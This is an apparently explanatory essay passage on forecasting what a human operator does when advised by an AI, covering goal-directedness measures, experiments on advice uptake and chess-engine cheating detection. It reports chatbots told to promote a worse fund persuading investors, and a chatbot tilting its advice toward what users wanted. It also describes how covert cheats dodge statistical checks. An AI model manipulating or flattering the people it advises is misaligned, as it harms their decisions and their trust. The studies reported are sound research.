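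When the advice agrees with the first impression, the odds multiply to 19 to 1, and the operator picks the shared option 95 per cent of the time. When it disagrees, the odds are 7.5 divided by 2.5, or 3 to 1 in the advisor's favour, so the operator follows the advice 75 per cent of the time. The informed-operator model therefore gains 0.349 nats. It has the same two adjustable numbers as the pair model, 2.02 and 0.92, which are the natural logarithms of 7.5 and 2.5. The number 2.02 represents the strength of a desire in the pair model and the strength of the operator's trust in the informed-operator model.

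But this works only if the observer can see the advice. An observer who cannot see it has to forecast it. If they know nothing about the advisor except that it agrees with the operator's goal 60 per cent of the time, the best they can do is to give the operator's preferred option a probability of

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.67

This forecast is the same as the one based on the operator alone. To improve on it, a forecaster needs to know which options the advisor will recommend, and therefore needs to know the advisor's objective.

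| What the observer has to go on, besides the operator's goal | Gain of the informed-operator model over chance |
|---|---|
| The advice itself | 0.349 |
| The advisor's objective, and enough information to work out every recommendation | 0.349 |
| The objective, with forecasts of the advice that are right nine times in ten | 0.235 |
| Only how often the advice agrees with the operator's goal | 0.059 |

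The gain therefore depends on what the observer can see. Someone who reads the manager's screen on Monday morning can predict the trade without knowing what the advisor's training rewarded. Someone who has to predict it on Sunday night is in Brown's position, and needs both the advisor's objective and good share-price forecasts. The objective is very useful to this second observer, but they could use it only to predict the advice, and then predict the manager as a person who trusts that advice. The two models then predict equally well. What that implies about whether a group can believe or want anything is a separate question.

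The two models would make different predictions for some choices. Suppose the options score equally on the advisor's objective and the advisor recommends one at random. An agent that wanted what the objective rewards would ignore the recommendation and take the operator's preferred option 72 per cent of the time. An operator who trusts the advisor wouldn't know that the recommendation was random, and would follow it as often as usual. A few dozen such choices would be more useful for comparing the models than hundreds of ordinary ones.

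Without that kind of test, it is hard to separate what people believe from what they want. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that tracks simulated agents as they move between 24 places of six kinds, and infers separately what each agent wants and which places it believes are available. The system's designers could check its answers because they had set the agents' beliefs and desires. They did not argue that behaviour alone was enough to identify those beliefs and desires. Nobody sets a manager's level of trust, so the nearest substitute for a known value is the odds the manager gives before a trade.

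### When the members change

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond extend this approach from single agents to groups. They count a group as one agent when treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts that behaviour successfully. The simple, one-agent model must fit the recorded behaviour and also give the right answer after someone intervenes on the detailed model, for instance by changing what one member wants.

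Their first example, an actor-critic system, resembles an advisor and an operator. In this common machine learning design, one part (the critic) learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the other (the actor) picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at a high prediction, so neither aims at the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the two can still be faithfully modelled as a single agent maximising the reward. An advisor that aims at accurate forecasts and an operator who acts on them could likewise pursue a goal together that neither pursues alone. The analogy is imperfect because the actor, unlike the operator, has no goals from outside the arrangement.

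Their second example is a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries, who vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. When each country used the median vote, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6 per cent compared with assuming that nothing would change. The reduction was 95.0 per cent under the more elaborate Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, treating countries as agents made the predictions 9.3 per cent worse. The citizens were similar in all three cases, so whether a country behaved like an agent depended on how it combined their preferences.

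They also proved that, under certain technical conditions, a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if each member's way of acting stays the same whatever changes around it. An example is an advisor whose training has ended, paired with a manager who would carry out its answers whatever happened. If the relation between share prices and rankings changed, neither would adjust. An observer could still describe the two as pursuing good rankings, but by this standard they would be more like a device. The argument no longer applies if the company regularly retrains the advisor on new results, or if the manager stops listening after a bad month.

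### Failing and not trying

Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, has since criticised measures of this kind for confusing goals with ability. An agent that cannot reach a goal looks much like one that doesn't want it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed scoring an agent by

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

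Researchers first tested how well language models could estimate the height of a simulated block when that was their only task. They then asked the models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, did worse on the towers than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements.

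The correction matters for the manager, who can put only 5 per cent of the fund into any one stock. A forecaster who ignores this limit will mistake small purchases of the biotech for a sign that the manager cares little about good rankings, when the manager bought as much as the limit allowed.

Even with this correction, behaviour can mislead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid that contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer might conclude that the model wanted the key, or that it was confused about whether keys were useful. The researchers recommend examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, which would help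 with the advisor but not with the human.

### Access to the environment and the choice of variables

MEG has two limits that make it hard to apply to a real manager. The first is that the forecaster must be able to run different policies in the environment, to find out what a soft-optimal agent would have achieved by acting differently. A record of what happened isn't enough. The invented example avoided this problem by stipulating which option each goal favoured. For a small fund, past share prices would provide much of this information, since anyone can use them to calculate what a different purchase would have earned. But if the fund is large enough to move prices, or if the operator is a doctor choosing treatments, nobody can look up what another choice would have led to.

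The score also depends on which variables the forecaster chooses. If they include the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably counts as perfectly goal-directed towards those actions, which is a mathematical version of the lectern problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only over outcomes. The forecaster can also leave out a variable that matters. If they don't measure the ranking of the fund's holdings, a pair that pursues only that ranking will get a low score. Similarly, a manager who buys a biotech one week and a utility the next may look aimless if the forecaster leaves out the advice, but perfectly obedient if they include it.

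A high score doesn't show that anyone wants the outcome for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues proved that when actions can affect a goal only through an intermediate outcome, they score at least as high for that outcome as for the goal. For example, if the manager's bonus depended only on how well the fund's holdings ranked, the trades would score at least as high for rankings as for the bonus, even if the manager cared only about the money.

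*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices such as where the observer draws the boundary between the system and everything else. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score describes only how well somebody's model fits the system. They ask, for example, whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also note that when two agents reason about each other, the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

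Dennett's reply to the charge of observer-dependence also applies here if the forecasters agree in advance on the boundary, the variables and what each of them may see. The figure of 0.349 nats in the invented example depends on a particular set of choices, on an observer who knows both goals, and on a record that shows only which of two options the operator took. Anyone who reports a predictive gain for a real operator and advisor should also report those conditions.

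## How far people act on the advice they get

The manager who sides with the advisor in three conflicts out of four was invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and only experiments can show what real people do. The size of any predictive gain depends on uptake, the degree to which a person's actions move toward the advice. The manager's own goals are enough to predict the trades if there is no uptake, and the advisor's training objective is enough if uptake is full. A model that uses both can do better only when uptake is partial.

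People are often advised to do what they were going to do anyway, so it is easy to overestimate how much they act on advice. A manager who has already chosen a utility before the advisor recommends it will seem to have followed the advice, even though it changed nothing. A good measurement therefore needs either the person's view before the advice or a comparison with similar people who got different advice.

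### Weight on advice

The usual measure in psychology compares two estimates by the same person:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager first thinks the biotech's drug trial has a 40 per cent chance of success, the advisor says 70 per cent, and the manager settles on 55. The weight on advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted it completely. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined, which is appropriate because such a case can't reveal any influence.

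Advice can change a person's beliefs a lot without changing what they do. A manager who fully adopts the advisor's figure of 70 per cent, a weight of 1, still has no reason to buy the biotech if their goal is returns, because even at that figure it loses money on average.

Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone in the group moved halfway towards the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it. In the second case, a forecaster who predicts a final estimate of 55 per cent for everyone will be wrong about every person.

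Psychologists studied advice long before chatbots, in judge-advisor experiments. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, hears an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Judges tended to discount the advice and stay close to their first estimate. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recount in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that earlier researchers also found that people reject guidance that conflicts with their prior opinions and often resist recommendations from algorithms. But the evidence on algorithms is mixed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite work from 2015 in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and work from 2019 in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's.

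### When the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave ran experiments with a chatbot whose accuracy they controlled. They gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. On about half the puzzles, chosen at random, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident explanation.

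People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender".

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach alone. Those who worked without it got only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. A fairer measure is how much people's answers changed when the advice changed. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent of the puzzles right when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, a difference of 39.5 percentage points. On the puzzles where they consulted it, the difference was at least 72.5 points. This is a minimum because they rejected only 20.2 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and sometimes replaced them with other wrong answers.

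By these figures, knowing whether the chatbot's answer was right improves a forecast of whether the person's answer will be right by about 0.08 nats per puzzle. The gain is about 0.30 nats on puzzles where the person consulted the chatbot. So a person who is very easily led by advice may still be hard to predict if they ask for it only half the time.

Puzzles with a built-in trap are an unusual task, and in this first study nobody earned more for getting them right. The fund manager's position is closer to an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Their participants chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent. Someone who paid in 45 units each period would do better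 with A whatever the index did, because

(45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8

Fund B was always better above about 67 units. The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, so its goal sometimes matched the investor's interest and sometimes opposed it.

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The share rose to 87.2 per cent when a chatbot promoted that fund and fell to 34.4 per cent when a chatbot promoted the worse one. In other versions, the chatbot supposedly came from the investor's bank, or the advisor was another participant who would earn a commission. The table compares how closely choices followed the advice in each case.

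| Source of advice | Right or better option chosen when the advisor backed it | Chosen when the advisor backed the other | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, puzzles (all) | 71.0% | 31.5% | 39.5 |
| Chatbot, puzzles (where consulted) | 92.7% | at most 20.2% | at least 72.5 |
| Neutral chatbot, funds | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, funds | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Human without financial training, funds | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |

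We can also use the fund choices to compare the models from the 100-choice example on real behaviour. We treat the better fund as the operator's goal and the promoted fund as the advisor's objective, and assume the two agreed half the time. For the neutral chatbot, knowing which fund it had to promote improves predictions far more than knowing which fund was better. The advisor-only model gains 0.15 nats per choice over random guessing, while the operator-alone model gains only 0.02. The pair model gains 0.18.

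Investors could simply have believed the chatbot without adopting its goal. Their choices fit an informed-operator model in which an investor's first impression favours the better fund by odds of about 1.9 to 1, and the investor then multiplies the odds of whichever fund the chatbot recommends by about 3.6. This model predicts that investors who got no advice would choose the better fund about 65 per cent of the time, and 63.7 per cent did. The choices of people with human advisors imply almost the same first impression, but they multiplied the odds by only about 2. The close match for investors without advice is encouraging for the informed-operator model, although a pair model with equivalent weights would make the same prediction for them.

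An important weakness of the experiment is that mistakes cost very little. Investors kept what their plans earned, converted at 400 units to the pound. For someone paying in 45 units a period, choosing the worse fund cost less than 4 pence on average. People who find a calculation tedious may reasonably let a chatbot do it when so little money is at stake, but they might not do the same with a pension.

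### Advice on personal decisions

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer that a researcher could mark as right. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or move far away, in roughly 6 per cent of a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's AI.

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice. They recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed these topics reported following its advice. In a control group that had talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests, 59.5 per cent reported following its advice.

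The headline figure is a poor estimate of how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour. It relies on participants' own reports, and they may have misremembered or tried to please. The researchers also didn't record what each person would have done without the conversation, so someone who already meant to go to bed earlier counts as having followed the chatbot's advice to do so. What people told the chatbot also shaped its advice. A forecaster could use the result to predict that most people will report doing at least some of what a chatbot suggests, but not to predict what they will do when it suggests something they don't want.

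In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real decision about how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Yet people rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. The best predictor of the final donation was the amount they had named before the conversation.

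This is weaker evidence than it looks that the person's own goals are enough to predict their behaviour, because the chatbot rarely opposed those goals. It explicitly or implicitly endorsed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, and almost never challenged it outright. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so its advice had shifted toward what the person in the conversation wanted.

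A forecaster who took the model's stand-alone answer as its objective would have predicted far larger donations than people made. In this experiment, the operators may have influenced the advisor more than it influenced them. The advice could still have had some effect on donations. The statistical evidence against an effect was fairly weak, and only the people who received advice had to state a preference first, which may have made them stick to it.

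### What conversation logs record

Experiments last minutes or weeks and use tasks that researchers chose. Companies that run chatbots have records of what people ask in their own lives, but those records usually end before anyone acts on the advice.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for situations in which a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or act against their own values. They called the third risk "action distortion potential". It included cases where users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, break-ups or job applications. Some users received exact wording and instructions on when to send it, answered "perfect" or "I'll send this", and came back for the next step.

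Severe cases of each of the three kinds appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real, and in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or roughly one in 5,500, they found evidence that a user had acted against their own values after using the AI's help. Typically the user had sent a message the AI had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. The researchers consider this rate a lower bound, because people can regret a message without telling the chatbot, or never realise that it didn't reflect what they wanted.

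The 0.018 per cent figure covers only cases in which the user acted on the AI's advice, noticed that this had done harm, and said so in the same conversation. It leaves out people who sent the AI's message and were happy with the result, and people who followed its advice on a technical problem, so it doesn't measure how often people act on advice.

Chat logs are good evidence of what people ask, what the AI recommends, and whether people say they accept the advice. They can also include a person's later report of what happened, which is better evidence of action than a promise to act. But a forecaster with no record of the act itself can't tell how many people called the AI's draft message "perfect" and then wrote their own. The forecaster also needs to know what the person first intended, because someone who copies the AI's message word for word may be carrying out a decision they had already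 made.

A fund would be easier to study because it records every trade and keeps the advisor's answers on file. If the manager also wrote down a planned trade each Monday before reading the advisor's answer, a researcher could measure how often the advice changed the trade.

### What changes uptake

The strongest experimental evidence concerns incentives and feedback. In their third study, Shaw and Nave told some of their 450 participants after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and paid them 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in a control group, and adopted 92.2 per cent of its right answers, compared with 87.6. The reward and feedback made them better at telling good advice from bad without making them more suspicious of all advice. The experiment can't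 separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and even these participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Higher stakes alone may have less effect on whether people follow advice. Luettgau and colleagues used AI graders to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of personal advice was. People reported following high-stakes and low-stakes advice about equally often, more than 60 per cent of the time. The study didn't randomly assign people to serious or trivial problems, so it can't rule out an effect of stakes. But perhaps people become more careful mainly when they can see the advisor's mistakes. Someone who leaves a career won't know within a week whether that was the right decision. The manager gets feedback every week, but it is noisy, because a purchase can make or lose money whether or not it was sensible.

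In Shaw and Nave's second study, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people do much worse when they had no AI to consult, but it had little effect on how often they followed a chatbot's wrong answers. People who consulted the chatbot under the limit followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for those with no time limit.

Across the three puzzle studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability were less likely to. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) notes that even experts reject some accurate recommendations and accept some wrong ones, depending partly on their confidence in their own first judgment and partly on the AI's stated confidence. It cites AI tools that sometimes led radiologists to make worse decisions.

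People are usually more likely to follow advice that is well explained. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. Knowledge at Wharton reports that people who at first resisted a chatbot's ethical advice became more accepting after seeing the quality of its reasoning. But advice with persuasive reasoning is not always good. Greubel and colleagues had another AI model rate how persuasive each conversation about the two funds was, and those ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage over human advisors. The chatbot had that advantage whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one.

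In the same experiment, investors who used the bank's chatbot were warned that another participant, representing the bank, might earn a bonus from their choice. Its advice was still followed as much as the neutral chatbot's. But the investors weren't told which fund would earn the bonus, so they had reason to be suspicious in general but couldn't identify the bad advice.

Uptake can also fall because people choose not to consult an advisor at all. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisors for everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40 per cent of choices, gave reasons that matched the person's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. When participants imagined new tasks, they rejected all three advisors in 12 per cent of choices if the AI would only advise them, and in 38 per cent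 if it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, but the results suggest that many people who are willing to hear an AI's advice want to make the final decision themselves and be free to ignore the advice.

### Advice that people can see is wrong

If people rejected advice at random, a forecaster could multiply every prediction by the same rate of uptake. But people reject some kinds of advice more than others. Wolczynski and colleagues handle this by estimating a separate probability of acceptance for each case in which the advice contradicts the person's first decision, given how confident the person and the AI each are. Writing a for that probability, a forecaster can predict the final act d with

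P(d) = a × [d is the advised act] + (1 − a) × P_own(d)

The bracket is 1 if the advisor recommended d and 0 otherwise, and P_own(d) is the probability of d given the operator's own goals. The formula approaches the advisor-only model as a nears 1 and the operator-alone model as a nears 0.

Suppose the manager accepts most recommendations for unfamiliar companies, so that a is 0.8 on a typical Monday. One Monday, the advisor recommends a company just after the manager has read that its accounts are fraudulent. Then a is close to zero, and the manager's wish to avoid large losses predicts the trade almost perfectly, even though the advisor's objective may still favour the share and the manager usually follows its advice. When operators reject advice they can see is wrong, their own goals predict their behaviour best.

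Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether people in the third puzzle study will adopt the chatbot's answer, and the answers are right half the time. People in the control group adopted right and wrong answers at similar rates, so knowing whether an answer was right improves the forecast by only about 0.005 nats. People in the group with rewards and feedback were much better at spotting wrong answers, so the same knowledge improves the forecast by about 0.085 nats. A forecaster therefore needs to know both what the advisor will recommend and how well the operator can spot wrong answers.

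Because people follow only some of the advice they get, it is also harder to find evidence for a joint goal. If an operator notices that the advice works against their own goal and rejects it, their own goal predicts the rejection. If they follow the advice without noticing the conflict, a mistaken belief explains the act at least as well as a joint goal does. The pair model would have a clearer advantage if operators followed advice that they knew went against their own goals, but none of these experiments shows that. Even the investors who knew about the bank's bonus could have believed that its chatbot was recommending the better fund.

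The users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted may come closer. Some of them wrote "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their intuition, which suggests that they had doubts before sending them. But they may still have believed that the AI knew better than they did how to get what they wanted.

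## Chess players who follow an engine

Few studies of advice record what each person would have done without it, but in chess there is a good estimate for every move. Millions of recorded games show how people of a given strength play unaided, and anyone can run an engine (a chess program) to see which move it recommends. A forecaster who suspects that someone is following an engine can therefore compare how well the operator-alone and advisor-only models predict each move.

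### Predicting an unaided player

Chess players have Elo ratings, which measure their strength from the results of their games. An adult beginner might be rated 600, masters start at 2200, and only the very best players reach 2800.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that predict the moves people will play, including their mistakes. Each network learned from the games of players in one rating band. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the person played the model's top-ranked move. Maia's highest accuracy was just over 52 per cent, and each network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

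Engines are worse than Maia at predicting human moves because they look for the best move, which weak players often miss. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Maia matched more than half the moves of players rated 1100, while Stockfish, the strongest engine, matched about 35 per cent. The gap narrows for stronger players, who find more of the engine's moves themselves.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single model for all skill levels. It takes both players' ratings as inputs, so researchers can keep a position fixed and change only the rating, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) did. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a rival model, Allie, that also uses the moves that led up to the position.

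Maia-3 is now the most accurate model. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games. It predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves, compared with 55.9 for Allie, 52.0 for Maia-2 and 51.6 for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, a language model not designed for chess, predicted 53.7 per cent. The test left out the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions in which a player was short of time.

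Predicting 57 per cent of moves correctly is impressive when a position usually offers 20 or more legal moves. But accuracy measures only how often the move a model rated most likely was the one played. To compare that model with a model of someone using an engine, a forecaster needs the log score.

### From an engine's evaluations to a player's moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and strong chess player, developed a method based on the value, measured in pawns, that an engine gives each legal move. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth worked out how often players of different ratings choose moves that are worse than the best one by a given amount. Regan writes in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024) that "other than move values, my model knows nothing about chess".

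If δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best move, the model first calculates

yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ / s)^c)

and then gives the move a probability of

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The number s is the player's sensitivity, and a lower value means that the player notices smaller differences between moves. The number c is consistency, which reflects how reliably the player avoids bad moves. The model also shrinks differences in value when one side is already well ahead, because people then care less about them. It resembles the soft-optimal model, except that each probability is a power of the best move's probability and not a multiple of it.

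Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, and the second and third are worse than the best by 0.1 and 0.4 of a pawn. With typical values of 0.10 for s and 0.5 for c, the model gives the three moves probabilities of 0.65, 0.31 and 0.04. For a less sensitive player, with s at 0.16, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, so this player makes the worst move twice as often.

Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the number of matches to expect from an honest player. Regan then calculates a z-score:

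z = (actual matches − expected matches) / √(Σ p₀(1 − p₀))

This is the number of standard deviations by which the player beat expectations. The full test combines it with two similar scores. One also counts moves equal in value to the best, and the other measures how much value the player's moves lost on average.

How often a player can be expected to match an engine depends heavily on the positions. In 2006, critics noticed that the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik had matched an engine on more than 80 per cent of his moves in one game. According to ChessBase, Regan showed that many of those moves were forced and that the match rate was normal without them. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, hinted that Hans Niemann had cheated to beat him. Niemann had matched the engine on 71 per cent of his moves, about ten percentage points more than players of Carlsen's class usually do.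 But many of the best moves in that game stood out, and Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper, that his model had projected 69 per cent.

Regan and Haworth's model treats each move as an independent choice, although people follow plans. Monroe and colleagues confirmed that this matters when they found that Maia-3 predicts moves much better if it is also given the previous seven positions. Regan now corrects for the dependence between moves afterwards.

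### Twenty-seven moves out of thirty

Suppose a player faces 30 positions with no forced or obvious move, and plays the engine's first choice in 27 of them. A model of an unaided player gives that choice a probability of 0.55 each time, and a model of an assisted player gives it 0.95. The assisted-player model's lead in total log score is

27 ln(0.95 / 0.55) + 3 ln(0.05 / 0.45) = 14.76 − 6.59 ≈ 8.2 nats

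so it gave the record about 3,500 times the probability that the unaided-player model did. Each of the three misses cost it 2.2 nats, four times what it gained from each match.

The figure of 0.55 is a high estimate of the player's usual match rate. *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) gives a match rate across all positions of 39 per cent for players rated 1400 and 61 per cent for those rated 2800. If a fifth of positions have an obvious best move, the rates for the rest are about 25 per cent and just over 50 per cent. For a weaker player whose usual rate was 0.40, the same 27 matches would be worth 15.9 nats.

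Odds of 3,500 to 1 don't take into account how rare cheating is. Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, compared with between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online. Multiplying the pre-test odds of cheating by 3,500 therefore gives very different odds that a player cheated in person and online.

| Players who cheat | Odds of cheating after the test | Probability |
|---|---|---|
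| 1 in 10,000 (in person) | 0.35 to 1 | 26% |
| 1 in 5,000 (in person) | 0.70 to 1 | 41% |
| 1 in 200 (online) | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 50 (online) | 72 to 1 | 99% |

So the player in the example is probably innocent if the games took place in a tournament hall, and almost certainly guilty if online.

The evidence is also weaker if someone tested many players before finding this one. An unaided player with a match rate of 0.55 would match the engine in 27 or more of 30 positions about once in 24,000 attempts. Regan notes that official prize tournaments produce nearly 100,000 player records a year. If each contained 30 positions like these, about four honest players a year would do as well by luck.

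By Regan's formula, the player's z-score is 3.9, which isn't enough for the International Chess Federation (FIDE) to presume cheating from statistics alone. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the threshold at 4.25 online, which an honest player would exceed about once in 100,000 tests, and at 5.00 in person, which an honest player would exceed about once in 3.5 million. If there is other evidence, such as a hidden phone, a score of 2.50 can support it. The false-alarm rates hold only if the model is accurate about how honest people play. Nobody knows how many cheats the test misses, because cheats who succeed are never confirmed.

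### Using the engine sparingly

The assisted player in the example follows the engine nearly all the time, but cheats can do well with much less help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of a weakened engine play each other and let a much stronger engine choose a few moves for White. White's average score rose from 0.51 without help to 0.71 with one well-timed move and 0.82 with two. Five of the stronger engine's moves at random times raised it only to about 0.59. These games were between engines, and a person might not know when to ask for help.

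Suppose a player follows the engine in one position out of five and otherwise plays unaided. By the formula for partial uptake, the probability of the engine's first choice is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64

or about 19 matches in 30 positions. A forecaster who tested that record against the model of a full-time cheat would find nearly 14 nats of evidence for innocence. Even with the right model of the player, reaching 8.2 nats would take an average of about 490 positions, compared with 20 for someone who follows the engine constantly.

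Regan told Time in 2022 that his test could miss someone who gained an advantage by cheating only once or twice a game, though he expected to catch a player who did it three times a game over nine games. American grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said he took Regan's results with "a large grain of salt" because he knew of a cheat the test had missed. At the time, FIDE had never punished anyone on statistical evidence alone.

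In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) also point out that the z-score depends on how many of the engine's moves a player found, but not on which ones. A cheat who gets help in the hardest positions and deliberately plays worse in easy ones can have the same score as an honest player. Their alternative test checks whether accuracy rises just after positions become difficult. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, it detected 98 per cent of blatant cheats and 46 per cent of moderate ones, but almost none of the subtle ones. They haven't tried it on real players.

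Comparing log scores move by move would partly close this gap. A match on a move that unaided players find only one time in twenty counts for ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9 nats, while a match on an obvious move counts for almost nothing.

Statistical accusations can also do harm when nobody else can check them. In July 2026, FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, mainly over his public accusations against other players. The commission didn't rule on whether his statistical method was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it.

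A careful cheat wants to avoid suspicion, a goal the engine lacks. Such a player will probably ask for help mostly at critical moments and sometimes choose the engine's fourth-best move over its first. Neither the advisor-only model nor any model of unaided play predicts this behaviour. The informed-operator model predicts it well, because it treats the player as one person who wants to win without being caught and believes what the engine shows. A forecaster therefore needs to know about both the engine and the player, but covert cheating gives little reason to attribute a goal to the pair.

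### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Dennett used chess to explain how the intentional stance can be useful even when it doesn't predict someone's exact action. A typical position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. A forecaster can rule out the rest by assuming that the opponent wants to win and sees the obvious dangers. If there are 30 legal moves and the opponent always plays one of six, a forecaster who splits the probability evenly among those six gains ln(30 / 6), or about 1.6 nats per move, over one who splits it evenly among all 30.

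An observer who is weaker than the engine will sometimes rule out good moves. The engine may sacrifice a rook for reasons the observer needs an hour to understand, or never understands. Such an observer should therefore assign some probability to moves that look like blunders.

The same observer can be very confident about the result. The Elo system predicts that a player rated Δ points above the opponent will score an average of

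1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* lists the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544. If a beginner plays every move it recommends against an opponent rated 2800, the formula predicts an average score of about 0.99. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines. But an observer rated 1400, who finds the engine's first choice only 39 per cent of the time, could safely bet on the beginner while getting most of the moves wrong.

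A forecaster who treats the beginner and the engine as one player rated about 3500 can make this forecast in a single step. The informed-operator model gives the same forecast, but the forecaster has to assume that the beginner wants to win and trusts the engine, and has to know that the trust is justified. The two models predict equally well, so the pair model's advantage here is its shorter description.

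Someone forecasting the fund manager's trades on a Sunday night will also find the result easier to predict than the trades themselves. Without good share-price forecasts, they can't tell which stock the manager will buy. But if the advisor has an excellent record and the manager usually follows it, they can predict that the fund's purchases will tend to finish high in the week's ranking. They couldn't predict that from the manager's wish for steady income alone.

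### When both sides may use an engine

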